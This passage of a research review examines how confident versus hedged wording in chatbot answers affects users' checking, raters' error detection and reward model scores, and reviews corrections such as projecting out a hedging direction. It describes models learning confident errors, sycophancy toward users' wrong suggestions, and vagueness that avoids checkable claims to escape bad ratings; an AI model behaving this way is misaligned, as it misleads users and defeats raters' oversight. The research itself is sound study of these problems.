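The largest difference in the table is between having an AI answer and not having one. People reported searching for 93% of the questions without AI and 19% with unhedged AI answers. Hedging the answers increased searching by far less than this drop. Some of the drop is reasonable, because people without AI had nothing else to go on and the AI's answers came with links.

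### Uncertainty scores and highlights

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a later experiment that used similar medical questions and logged both link clicks and web searches. All 192 participants read the same AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw the answer with its less certain words highlighted. The fourth saw the answer broken into a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own uncertainty score.

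None of the three groups that saw signs of doubt showed a statistically significant increase in clicking or searching, and the group with the diagram checked less. Its members opened links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One of them said the AI tool had seemed to summarise all the key information. Highlighting uncertain words left checking about the same but raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%.

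The diagram gave people arguments to read as well as scores, so the scores may not have caused the drop in checking. The diagram may also have helped people choose what to check, because those who saw it checked wrong answers more often than right ones, while those without uncertainty information did not clearly do so. But it did not help them answer correctly. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

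These displays differ from a chatbot writing "I'm not sure", but the results suggest that more visible doubt does not always lead to more checking. A detailed account of an answer's weak points can make it look as if someone has already checked the answer.

How unsure an AI seems does not determine how many of its errors people accept. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), participants judged an AI's advice about moves in a board game. Two hedged versions of the AI seemed about equally unsure to them, yet they accepted wrong moves 13.8 percentage points more often from one than from the other.

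### Choosing to rely or to look it up

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked people to choose between using an AI's response to a question and looking the answer up later. The participants were bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Each person saw 60 difficult geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. They saw only the beginning of the AI's reply to each question, such as "It is most likely", without the answer itself.

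This design isolates expressed confidence well, because people had only the opening words to judge by. But the experiment measured whether people said they would check, and nobody looked anything up. People might check less often than they said if they had to do the work.

Participants relied on strong phrases such as "It is definitely" about 65% of the time on average, more often than on moderate or weak ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), from which Rathi and colleagues took their questions, measured reliance on dozens of individual English openings and found a much wider range. Reliance was 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

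Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, which contain no phrase about certainty. This matters because language models seldom add such phrases unless asked. A developer who removed every "definitely" and "certainly" from a chatbot's answers would not change a plain statement such as "The Suez Canal opened in 1871."

To estimate the danger from confident errors, Rathi and colleagues combined people's behaviour with the models' error rates:

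overreliance risk = share of strong phrases that people rely on × share of the model's strongly worded answers that are wrong

The table shows the results in percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for the smallest model they tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strong phrases | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
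| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 34.2 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

This risk score is the share of confident answers that are wrong and go unchecked, or w × (1 − c) in the notation of the probability model, if everyone who intends to look something up does so. It covers only strongly worded answers, so a model that rarely used strong phrases could have a high score and still mislead few people. The error rates come from translated exam questions in many subjects, but the reliance rates come from geography trivia. Both models date from 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems, though human behaviour may have changed less.

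The Japanese results show why a developer cannot predict users' reliance just by counting hedges. Most of the phrases GPT-4o produced in Japanese were weak, in keeping with ordinary Japanese usage. But the same bilingual participants relied more on phrases of every strength in Japanese than in English. Readers have less reason to treat "I think" as a warning where people say it routinely.

### Having an AI answer at all

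In Kim and colleagues' experiment, having an AI answer mattered more than its wording. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied the effect of access to AI answers in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. Some participants had access to its answers and others did not, and everyone could decline to answer.

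In the first two experiments, the share of "I don't know" and similar responses fell from 36% without AI to 6% with it, and from 44% to 3%. The later experiments showed the same pattern. In the last one, where the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, the share fell from 35% to 1% among participants not paid for accuracy.

Across the experimental groups that were not paid for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with AI 9.2%. The people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the AI's advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right on their own. The AI also raised their confidence, which in the one experiment that measured it averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with AI when accuracy was not paid for.

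Marcoccia and colleagues varied access to AI and measured *abstention*, the choice not to answer. They did not compare confident answers with hesitant ones, so they could not separate the effect of tone from that of having any answer to copy. They suggest several possible explanations: the AI's wording was fluent, people trusted the AI, or having an answer available made it feel easier to commit to one.

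Abstention is also only indirect evidence about checking. A person who types "I don't know" has not looked anything up, and the researchers did not record whether anyone consulted other sources. But people who realise that they don't know something have a reason to look it up, and the AI's answers seem to have kept people from realising this.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The researchers expected payment to make people decline more often and AI access to weaken this effect. Payment made people decline more often in some comparisons, but the researchers found no sign that AI access weakened the effect.

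Payment made people more careful with the AI. In the first of these experiments, they asked for its advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. In the second, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, abstention among people with AI rose from 2% to 8%. Marcoccia and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission. By the same reasoning, raters who are paid the same for careless and careful judgments may have little reason to resist a wrong answer.

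The advice in these experiments was almost always wrong, which exaggerates how often people get wrong advice in ordinary use. When a chatbot is usually right, adopting its answer instead of saying "I don't know" is often sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether abstention falls as far in that case.

### Friendly and conversational answers

Confident answers are often also friendly and conversational, so readers can easily mistake an experiment on friendliness for one on confidence. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar that varied how conversational a chatbot was. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a prepared set and got a false answer, such as that ginger can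 be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who saw the more conversational version found the information more credible.

Liao and Sundar also tested a verification tool that let people see whether evidence supported the answer. One group could click a button to use the tool, a second had to click it before continuing, a third saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and a fourth had no tool. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. Trust in the AI fell only among participants who clicked, so the warning icon alone did not lower it.

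People who choose to click an optional button may already have been more doubtful, so their lower trust is weak evidence that checking reduces trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who saw it had to click. The finding on conversational style concerns credibility, which people could judge without checking anything. It fits the idea that style makes an answer more believable, but does not show whether style also makes people check less.

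*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) addressed that question with a browser extension that recorded which pages people opened. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was right about half the time. One group used a neutral chatbot, and the other used one that gave the same information in a warm style, beginning with "Amazing question!" and adding emojis. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search.

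Warmth had no significant effect on whether people opened other sources, but it made them more likely to choose the chatbot's answer when that answer was wrong. It roughly doubled the estimated odds of doing so, although the margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly a fourfold increase. Accuracy on the same questions was not significantly lower, which is possible because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong option. If the effect on agreement is real, a chatbot's style can increase overreliance without reducing checking.

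Whether participants checked depended mostly on the individual. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never opened one. People who expressed more trust in chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. The researchers treat this trust as existing before the task, but they asked about it only afterward, so using the chatbot may have affected what participants reported. Participants also opened websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

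The participants did not, however, check wrong answers more often than right ones. A check can correct a rating only when the answer is wrong, and these participants seem to have had little sense of which answers were wrong. They did check often, opening an outside source for more than 60% of the questions. But other users may not check as they did, because the page had a search button, the participants knew that the extension was tracking them, and most people who began the survey left when they learned that they had to install it.

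### What the measured rates would do to ratings

The checking rates from Kim and colleagues can replace the invented ones in the first worked example. Suppose users check 34.1% of hedged errors and 23.0% of unhedged ones, the rates at which people reported searching in the group with first-person hedges. With everything else unchanged, the positivity rate is about 84% for the hedged style and 89% for the unhedged one, a gap of 5 points instead of 12. The unhedged style would lose its advantage if it were wrong about one and a half times as often as the hedged style, compared with two and a half times in the original example.

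This is a rough calculation from one experiment. The search rates are self-reported and cover right and wrong answers together. If link clicks were the measure of checking, the hedged style would have a small advantage instead.

The worked example also assumed that a check finds the error 80% of the time, which may be too optimistic for hard questions. In Kim and colleagues' group without AI, people searched the internet for nearly every question. They answered only 65% of the questions that the AI had got wrong correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had given the chatbot the most common misleading answers from search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake. People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, though they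 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

If a check found only 30% of errors, the gap in positivity would shrink from 5 points to about 2. Both styles would get good ratings for most of their mistakes, and extra checking would do little to make their ratings differ. An experiment that records only whether people open a source can therefore overstate how much checking improves the ratings.

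Among these experiments, the closest evidence on how hedging might affect ratings comes from Kim and colleagues, who asked participants at the end of the experiment how willing they were to use the system. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 3.25 among people who saw no hedges and 2.91 among those who saw first-person hedges, even though the second group had answered more questions correctly with the system's help.

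## Experiments on raters and audits of reward models

The experiments on checking collected few ratings of individual answers. Other researchers have asked people to mark the errors in assertive and hesitant answers, then compared the marks with their own. Auditors of reward models have given the models answers that differ in tone and compared the scores. Raters miss more errors when an answer is assertive, and reward models give hedged answers much lower scores. It is less clear whether the missed errors cause the reward models' bias.

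### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models were given a hidden instruction to answer assertively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they did not. Other instructions were to use simple or complex language, and some answers had no style instruction.

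Crowdworkers then judged 1,500 of these answers. One group scored quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, including false statements and statements that misrepresented the prompt. The researchers marked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

The table gives the results as percentages. It excludes refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

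| | Cautious | No style instruction | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error, according to crowdworkers | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Factual error, according to researchers | 12.5 | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| Share of factual errors missed, at least | 43 | 79 | 91 |
| Inconsistent with prompt, according to crowdworkers | 8.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Inconsistent with prompt, according to researchers | 14.6 | 15.2 | 19.3 |
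| Share of inconsistencies missed, at least | 42 | 67 | 87 |

The researchers found factual errors in twice as many assertive answers as cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them in less than a third as many. The rows for missed errors follow from the other figures. They are minimums, because some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been on answers that were correct. On these figures the false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve, was at least 91% for assertive answers. (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues later measured this rate directly, before and after RLHF.)

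The exact percentages are uncertain. The 300 answers were spread over five styles, or about 60 per style, so the researchers' rates of 12.5% and 24.6% represent roughly 6 and 14 errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they call their own marks not strictly unbiased. In an earlier experiment, they combined four crowdworkers' marks by taking the most common one. If they did the same here, they did not count errors that only one crowdworker noticed, and individual crowdworkers may have missed fewer errors than the table suggests. The instructions also changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But none of these problems easily explains why crowdworkers marked errors less often as answers became more assertive, while the researchers marked them more often.

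The crowdworkers' instructions told them to use Wikipedia or Google to check for factual errors, but Hosking and colleagues do not report whether they did. The pay suggests that they had little time to check. Workers received 60 pence for each pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two answers and judging each answer for all seven kinds of error.

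Fewer searches cannot be the whole explanation, however. Crowdworkers also missed inconsistencies with the prompt in the same pattern, and a rater can find those just by rereading the prompt. They marked 1.2% of assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%, but the two groups differed by only about two percentage points for the cautious answers and those without a style instruction. Repetition is unrelated to truth, so these raters were not simply treating a firm tone as evidence of accuracy. They may have read assertive answers less closely, or formed a good first impression and marked everything else to match.

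The earlier experiment supports the idea that raters' general impression of an answer affects how they judge its facts. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hesitancy could have the same effect, in which case some of the errors that crowdworkers marked in cautious answers were not real errors.

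Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers missed at least 80% of the factual errors in simply worded answers and 76% in complex ones. They seem to be more lenient when an answer sounds more assertive, but not in response to every sign of expertise.

### From missed errors to scores

A rater's failure to notice an error matters for training only if noticing it would have lowered the score. In their earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the error marks on 900 texts with quality scores from other crowdworkers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Crowdworkers agreed with each other most about refusals, which are easy to spot, and least about factual errors.

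Quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). This doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness itself, because better answers may also seem more assertive. But cautious answers received the lowest scores of any style, and assertive answers scored slightly higher than answers written without a style instruction.

If users in the first worked example noticed errors as often as the crowdworkers marked them, and clicked at the same rates, the assertive style would have a positivity rate of 93% and the cautious style 80%, even though the researchers found factual errors twice as often in the assertive answers. Ordinary users probably notice fewer errors than the crowdworkers, who were paid to look for them.

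Asking raters to look for errors before scoring might help. Crowdworkers who first marked errors gave quality scores that tracked those errors more closely than did the scores of people who only judged quality. Part of the difference could be an artefact, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so one overall impression could have shaped both.

Raters might also learn to discount a confident tone if they regularly found out which answers were right. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants played 50 rounds of a quiz with an AI assistant and saw the result after every round. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and earned nothing for looking the answer up.

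For one group of 25 people, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and participants relied on these 73% of the time. In the last 30 rounds the assistant was confident only when it was right, but participants made the better choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had started with an assistant that hedged some of its right answers. Experience made people warier of the confident assistant, and they still hadn't recovered after 30 accurate rounds. A rater who never learns the right answers has even less information for judging when to rely on a confident assistant.

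Neither study can show whether failing to check answers is related to how people rate them. Hosking and colleagues varied tone and collected ratings, but did not report who looked anything up. In the quiz, researchers recorded whether people chose to look an answer up, but nobody rated the answers.

### A bias against hedging

If raters favour confident answers, preference data should reflect this. *Relying on the Unreliable* counted phrases of certainty and doubt in four public data sets used to train an open reward model. They included comparisons collected by OpenAI and Anthropic, and one synthetic set.

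Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. The data therefore show a bias against hedging but not one in favour of emphatic certainty.

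A penalty on hedging pushes a model towards plain statements, which readers rely on at least as readily as emphatic ones. To counter this, a developer would have to protect justified hedges. If raters rewarded emphasis instead, models would learn to write "definitely" and "certainly", and a developer could count those words and correct for them.

Hedged answers are at a slight disadvantage in the data. If only one answer in each relevant pair contains a hedge, the hedged answer wins about 47% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. The confident error leads by about the same amount in the paired worked example, so training could magnify this gap in the same way.

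The raters may also have had good reason to reject hedged texts. Writers and models tend to hedge when they know less, and the counts are not adjusted for correctness. The counts also do not include whether raters looked anything up, so they cannot distinguish skipped checks from a dislike of hedging.

Finished models show a similar pattern. When researchers asked models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to express their certainty, versions without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and versions with RLHF did the reverse. A penalty on hedges alone could produce this reversal. Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same quality score, answers from Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than answers from a Cohere model tuned on preference scores without the reinforcement learning step. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed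 in many other ways.

### What reward models score higher

A reward model's only input is the prompt and the answer, so its scoring involves no source check that could be skipped or done badly. An audit can therefore test how tone affects its scores without uncertainty about what a human rater looked up.

*Relying on the Unreliable* audited the open reward model trained on its four data sets. It paired questions about capital cities with responses built on 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged statements would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than any in the data. The test responses were very short and probably unlike most of the training text, so the size of the gap may not carry over to full answers.

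In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor stated confidence when the content of the answers is identical. They took answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which each pair has a better and a worse answer. They added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then ended each answer with a random score that was either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently gave more reward to the one with the higher confidence score.

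This is desirable when the answer is good, but the models did the same with the worse answer of each pair. When the researchers attached a high score to the worse answer and a low score to the better one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than without scores.

Because the two copies were identical, unnoticed errors in the answers can't explain the preference. Raters are also unlikely to have taught it directly, since Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores. The reward models must have extended something else they had learned. This could be the raters' dislike of hedging, or an association from ordinary text, where a self-assigned score of 2 out of 10 usually accompanies poor work. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

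*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how five open reward models weigh tone against correctness, using questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. The five included the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each answer was either stated plainly ("The answer is…") or hedged with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model that can identify the right answer should rank the plain right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the plain wrong answer.

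The reward models usually scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one, when it should be the other way round. On school mathematics problems, the leading model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 0.7% of the time. The one clear exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on one set of factual questions.

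Hedging the right answer also lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The paper's text gives this drop as 22.6%, but the detailed results show that it is in percentage points, with losses for individual models ranging from 9.4 to 30.6. Averaged over models and tests, the models picked the hedged right answer over the plain wrong one about 44% of the time, which implies about 66% without the hedge, a relative drop of about a third.

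This is the same comparison as "1871" against "1869, I think". The invented raters in the paired worked example picked the confident error 53% of the time, and these reward models picked it in about 56% of comparisons. But the models were scoring formulaic answers to test questions, and a natural hedge in a longer explanation might lower the score less.

The older reward model that had scored hedges harshly in the capital-city test had the smallest penalty, 9.4 points. Even without hedges, it picked the right answer only about half the time, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its small penalty is therefore not evidence that it treats hedged answers fairly.

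### Whether reward models copy their raters

A reward model could exaggerate its raters' preferences or acquire some that they never had. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by comparing how people and reward models judged the same pairs of answers. They studied five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to strengthen that feature while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority view.

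Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, often disagreed with people. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across reward models and AI judges, and exceeded 50% for the reward models on jargon and vagueness. On average, people slightly disfavoured the strengthened features (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. Where only one answer contained jargon, the raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn such slight imbalances into strong preferences. The 47–53 lean against hedges is about as small as the lean towards jargon, so the same process could explain the large hedging penalties in the audits. But expressed confidence was not one of the five features Bharadwaj's team studied, and nobody in these studies traced the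 hedging penalty back to particular human choices.

Vagueness is the closest of the five to confident errors, but it differs from hedging, because a hedged answer can be specific ("1869, I think") and a vague one can be stated confidently ("The canal opened in the nineteenth century"). Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because they are harder to prove false. A model could then avoid bad ratings by making fewer claims that can be checked. The people in their experiment liked vague answers much less than the reward models did, but the recruitment instructions for most of the comparisons had asked for detailed written justifications, and raters working quickly may be more forgiving.

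### Removing the hedging penalty

Fein and colleagues corrected existing reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from that list. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain answers, and took the difference between the averages. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference gives a direction, p, that stands for hedging. For every new answer they then computed

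corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far h points in the hedging direction and α sets the strength of the correction, normally 1. The model computes the score from the corrected list, so a hedge can no longer change the score along that direction.

After the correction, the average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about zero. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the leading model scored the hedged right answer above the plain wrong one 73% of the time, up from 46%. Models still usually scored the plain version higher when they could identify the right answer, and mostly favoured the hedged version when they could not. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers many other kinds of task, remained at 70.1%.

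The effect was modest on those broader tasks. The researchers collected 257 comparisons in which the correction changed the winner and asked GPT-5.1 to rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The new winners averaged 3.3 and the old ones 2.4.

A second test showed that the correction can be too strong. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether that model had picked the right answer. A full-strength correction for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the leading one. At half strength, the leading model's correlation stayed at 0.35. The direction that the correction removed from that model evidently also carried information about correctness. A developer would have to tune the strength separately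 for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

Efforts to stop reward models from favouring long answers have also overcorrected. Four of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested were worse at recognising a correct answer when it was wordy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the models to keep favouring the original choice. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by 4 or 5 points for list formatting and sycophancy, because before retraining the models had not favoured those features more than people did. A developer could build similar examples for unjustified certainty, but would need to know which answers were wrong.

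Sycophancy has proved harder to remove. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Fein and colleagues found that the problem remains in newer reward models. When they took questions that each model could answer and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt, the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction did not solve this, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. A reward model's bias against hedging can lie largely along one direction, but its response to a user's opinion depends on the question and on the model's knowledge.

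Fein and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their corrected scores for hedging. Their results show that a developer can change which answers a reward model scores highly, but not how much this would change the answers users see.

### Rewarding confidence only for better answers

Leng and colleagues did train chatbots with their correction. They tried two versions, both meant to reward high confidence in good answers and low confidence in poor ones.

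For the first version, they made four copies of the answers in each preference pair, attaching a high and a low confidence score to both the chosen and the rejected answer. They then retrained the reward model, R, to make this loss small:

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The first term trains the model to favour high confidence on chosen answers, and the second trains it to favour low confidence on rejected ones.

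The other version leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. The program removes the confidence score from an answer, obtains the reward r for what remains, and computes

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

where "average" is a running average of recent rewards and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, a confidence of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.8. If it scores one point below, the same confidence costs 0.8, and a confidence of 0.1 would have earned 0.8.

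The table shows calibration errors for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Test | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
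| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both versions reduced the error on every test, while accuracy and scores for general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF. But the remaining errors were largest where the model's knowledge was weakest. On the mathematics problems, the model was right only about 11% of the time, and even after correction its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 80 percentage points. In the probability model, too, confident errors did the most damage on questions beyond a model's knowledge.

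Lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. On the common-sense questions, a right answer had about a 58% chance of having a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 50% would be chance level. After correction, the figure was 56% with the retrained reward model and 58% with the adjusted reward. Much of the drop in calibration error on these questions probably came from lower confidence on all answers.

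Leng and colleagues did better on this measure with a related method, which adds their loss to direct preference optimisation, a way of training a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On mathematics problems where the model wrote out its reasoning, calibration error fell from 42 points to 19, and the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one rose from 53% to 72%. Some of the drop in calibration error came from the extra training data, since ordinary training on the same pairs reduced it to 35.

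These methods act on numerical confidence scores that the model was asked to give. Someone who asks when the Suez Canal opened does not usually ask for a score, so a developer would also need to show that the training improves the hedges in ordinary prose.

None of the methods requires an answer key, so they are easy to apply. They use the raters' choices, or a reward model trained on those choices, to determine which answers deserve confidence. If the raters chose "1871" because they missed the error, the retrained reward model learns to reward high confidence in "1871". The correction can reduce a general bias towards high confidence scores, but it cannot detect errors that the raters overlooked.

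## Records of checking and rating on live services

In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, paid raters missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, even though they were told to look for errors. Users of live chatbots aren't told to do this, but companies' logs give some idea of how often they check and rate answers.

### How often users rate answers

Google's programmers use an AI assistant inside their code editor, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines nine weeks of logs from 372 randomly chosen programmers who had made more than ten requests each. They clicked a thumb on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. The researchers think the programmers had little reason to interrupt their work. The per-turn rate is about six times that of hearts on Meta's chatbot,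 though a heart can only express approval.

Most thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, are positive. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 and found that 79.8% were positive. The monthly rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. They took about the same number of interactions from every full month, so their sample does not show whether users were rating more or less often.

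The positivity rate can rise without a fall in errors. At the invented clicking rates in the first worked example, users find errors in about 10% of answers when the positivity rate is 72.8%, and in about 5.5% when it is 83.7%. This drop could mean that Claude made 45% fewer errors, or that it made the same number and users noticed 45% fewer of them. Anthropic released stronger models during the year, so better answers probably explain part of the rise, but the clicks alone cannot show how much.

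Software development was the largest topic among rated conversations, but its share fell over the year while the shares of mental health, relationships and other personal topics grew. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users may have fewer basic failures to report, so other conversations would make up more of the ratings.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic says people are more likely to rate conversations that were notably helpful or bad. When users believe a wrong date, the conversation usually seems like neither to them. Many confident errors may therefore get no rating, which would limit the harm they do through thumbs data but also keep the developer from seeing them.

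### Checking that appears in the conversation

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. A Claude model marked whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours, including checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Yet they had put more effort into their instructions. For example, they were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format.

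With this many conversations, a gap of 3.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. A lack of back-and-forth doesn't easily explain it either, because users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were generally much more likely to question it, and refinement was more common in the conversations with artifacts.

Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to question a polished document or a working app because it looks finished. Facts may also matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of a web page. Or users may check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code, testing the app or showing a draft to a colleague. This last explanation is especially plausible for code, because running a program is the obvious way to test it. If it is right, users may have checked artifacts at least as much as other answers.

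Users can also silently compare an answer with what they already know. The index therefore measures only how often people check within the conversation, which may be a small part of their checking. It also concerns polish rather than expressed confidence. The researchers did not record whether the unchecked answers were wrong or how users rated them.

Surveys can cover checking that leaves no record. For the 2025 paper *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

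In this survey, "confidence" means the user's trust in the AI, not how certain the AI sounds. A confident tone might raise that trust, but the survey did not test this. People may also have sensibly thought less about tasks that the AI did well. Still, the result agrees with the browser experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. Both studies relied on people's own reports of their trust.

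### Ratings from users who adopted false beliefs

*Who's in Charge?* provides the closest field evidence on whether users approve of answers that mislead them. Sharma and colleagues studied what they call disempowerment, in which an AI leads people towards false beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how likely each conversation was to have one of these effects, from "none" to "severe". The model also looked for signs that the effect had occurred, such as a user saying "you've opened my eyes" after Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory, or regretting having sent a message that Claude had written.

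The researchers then compared the positivity rates of these conversations with the baseline for all rated interactions.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

Users who had apparently come to believe something false rated their conversations more favourably than users in general, as the probability model predicts for unnoticed errors. The low ratings in the other two categories also fit the model, because those users often expressed regret and so knew that something had gone wrong.

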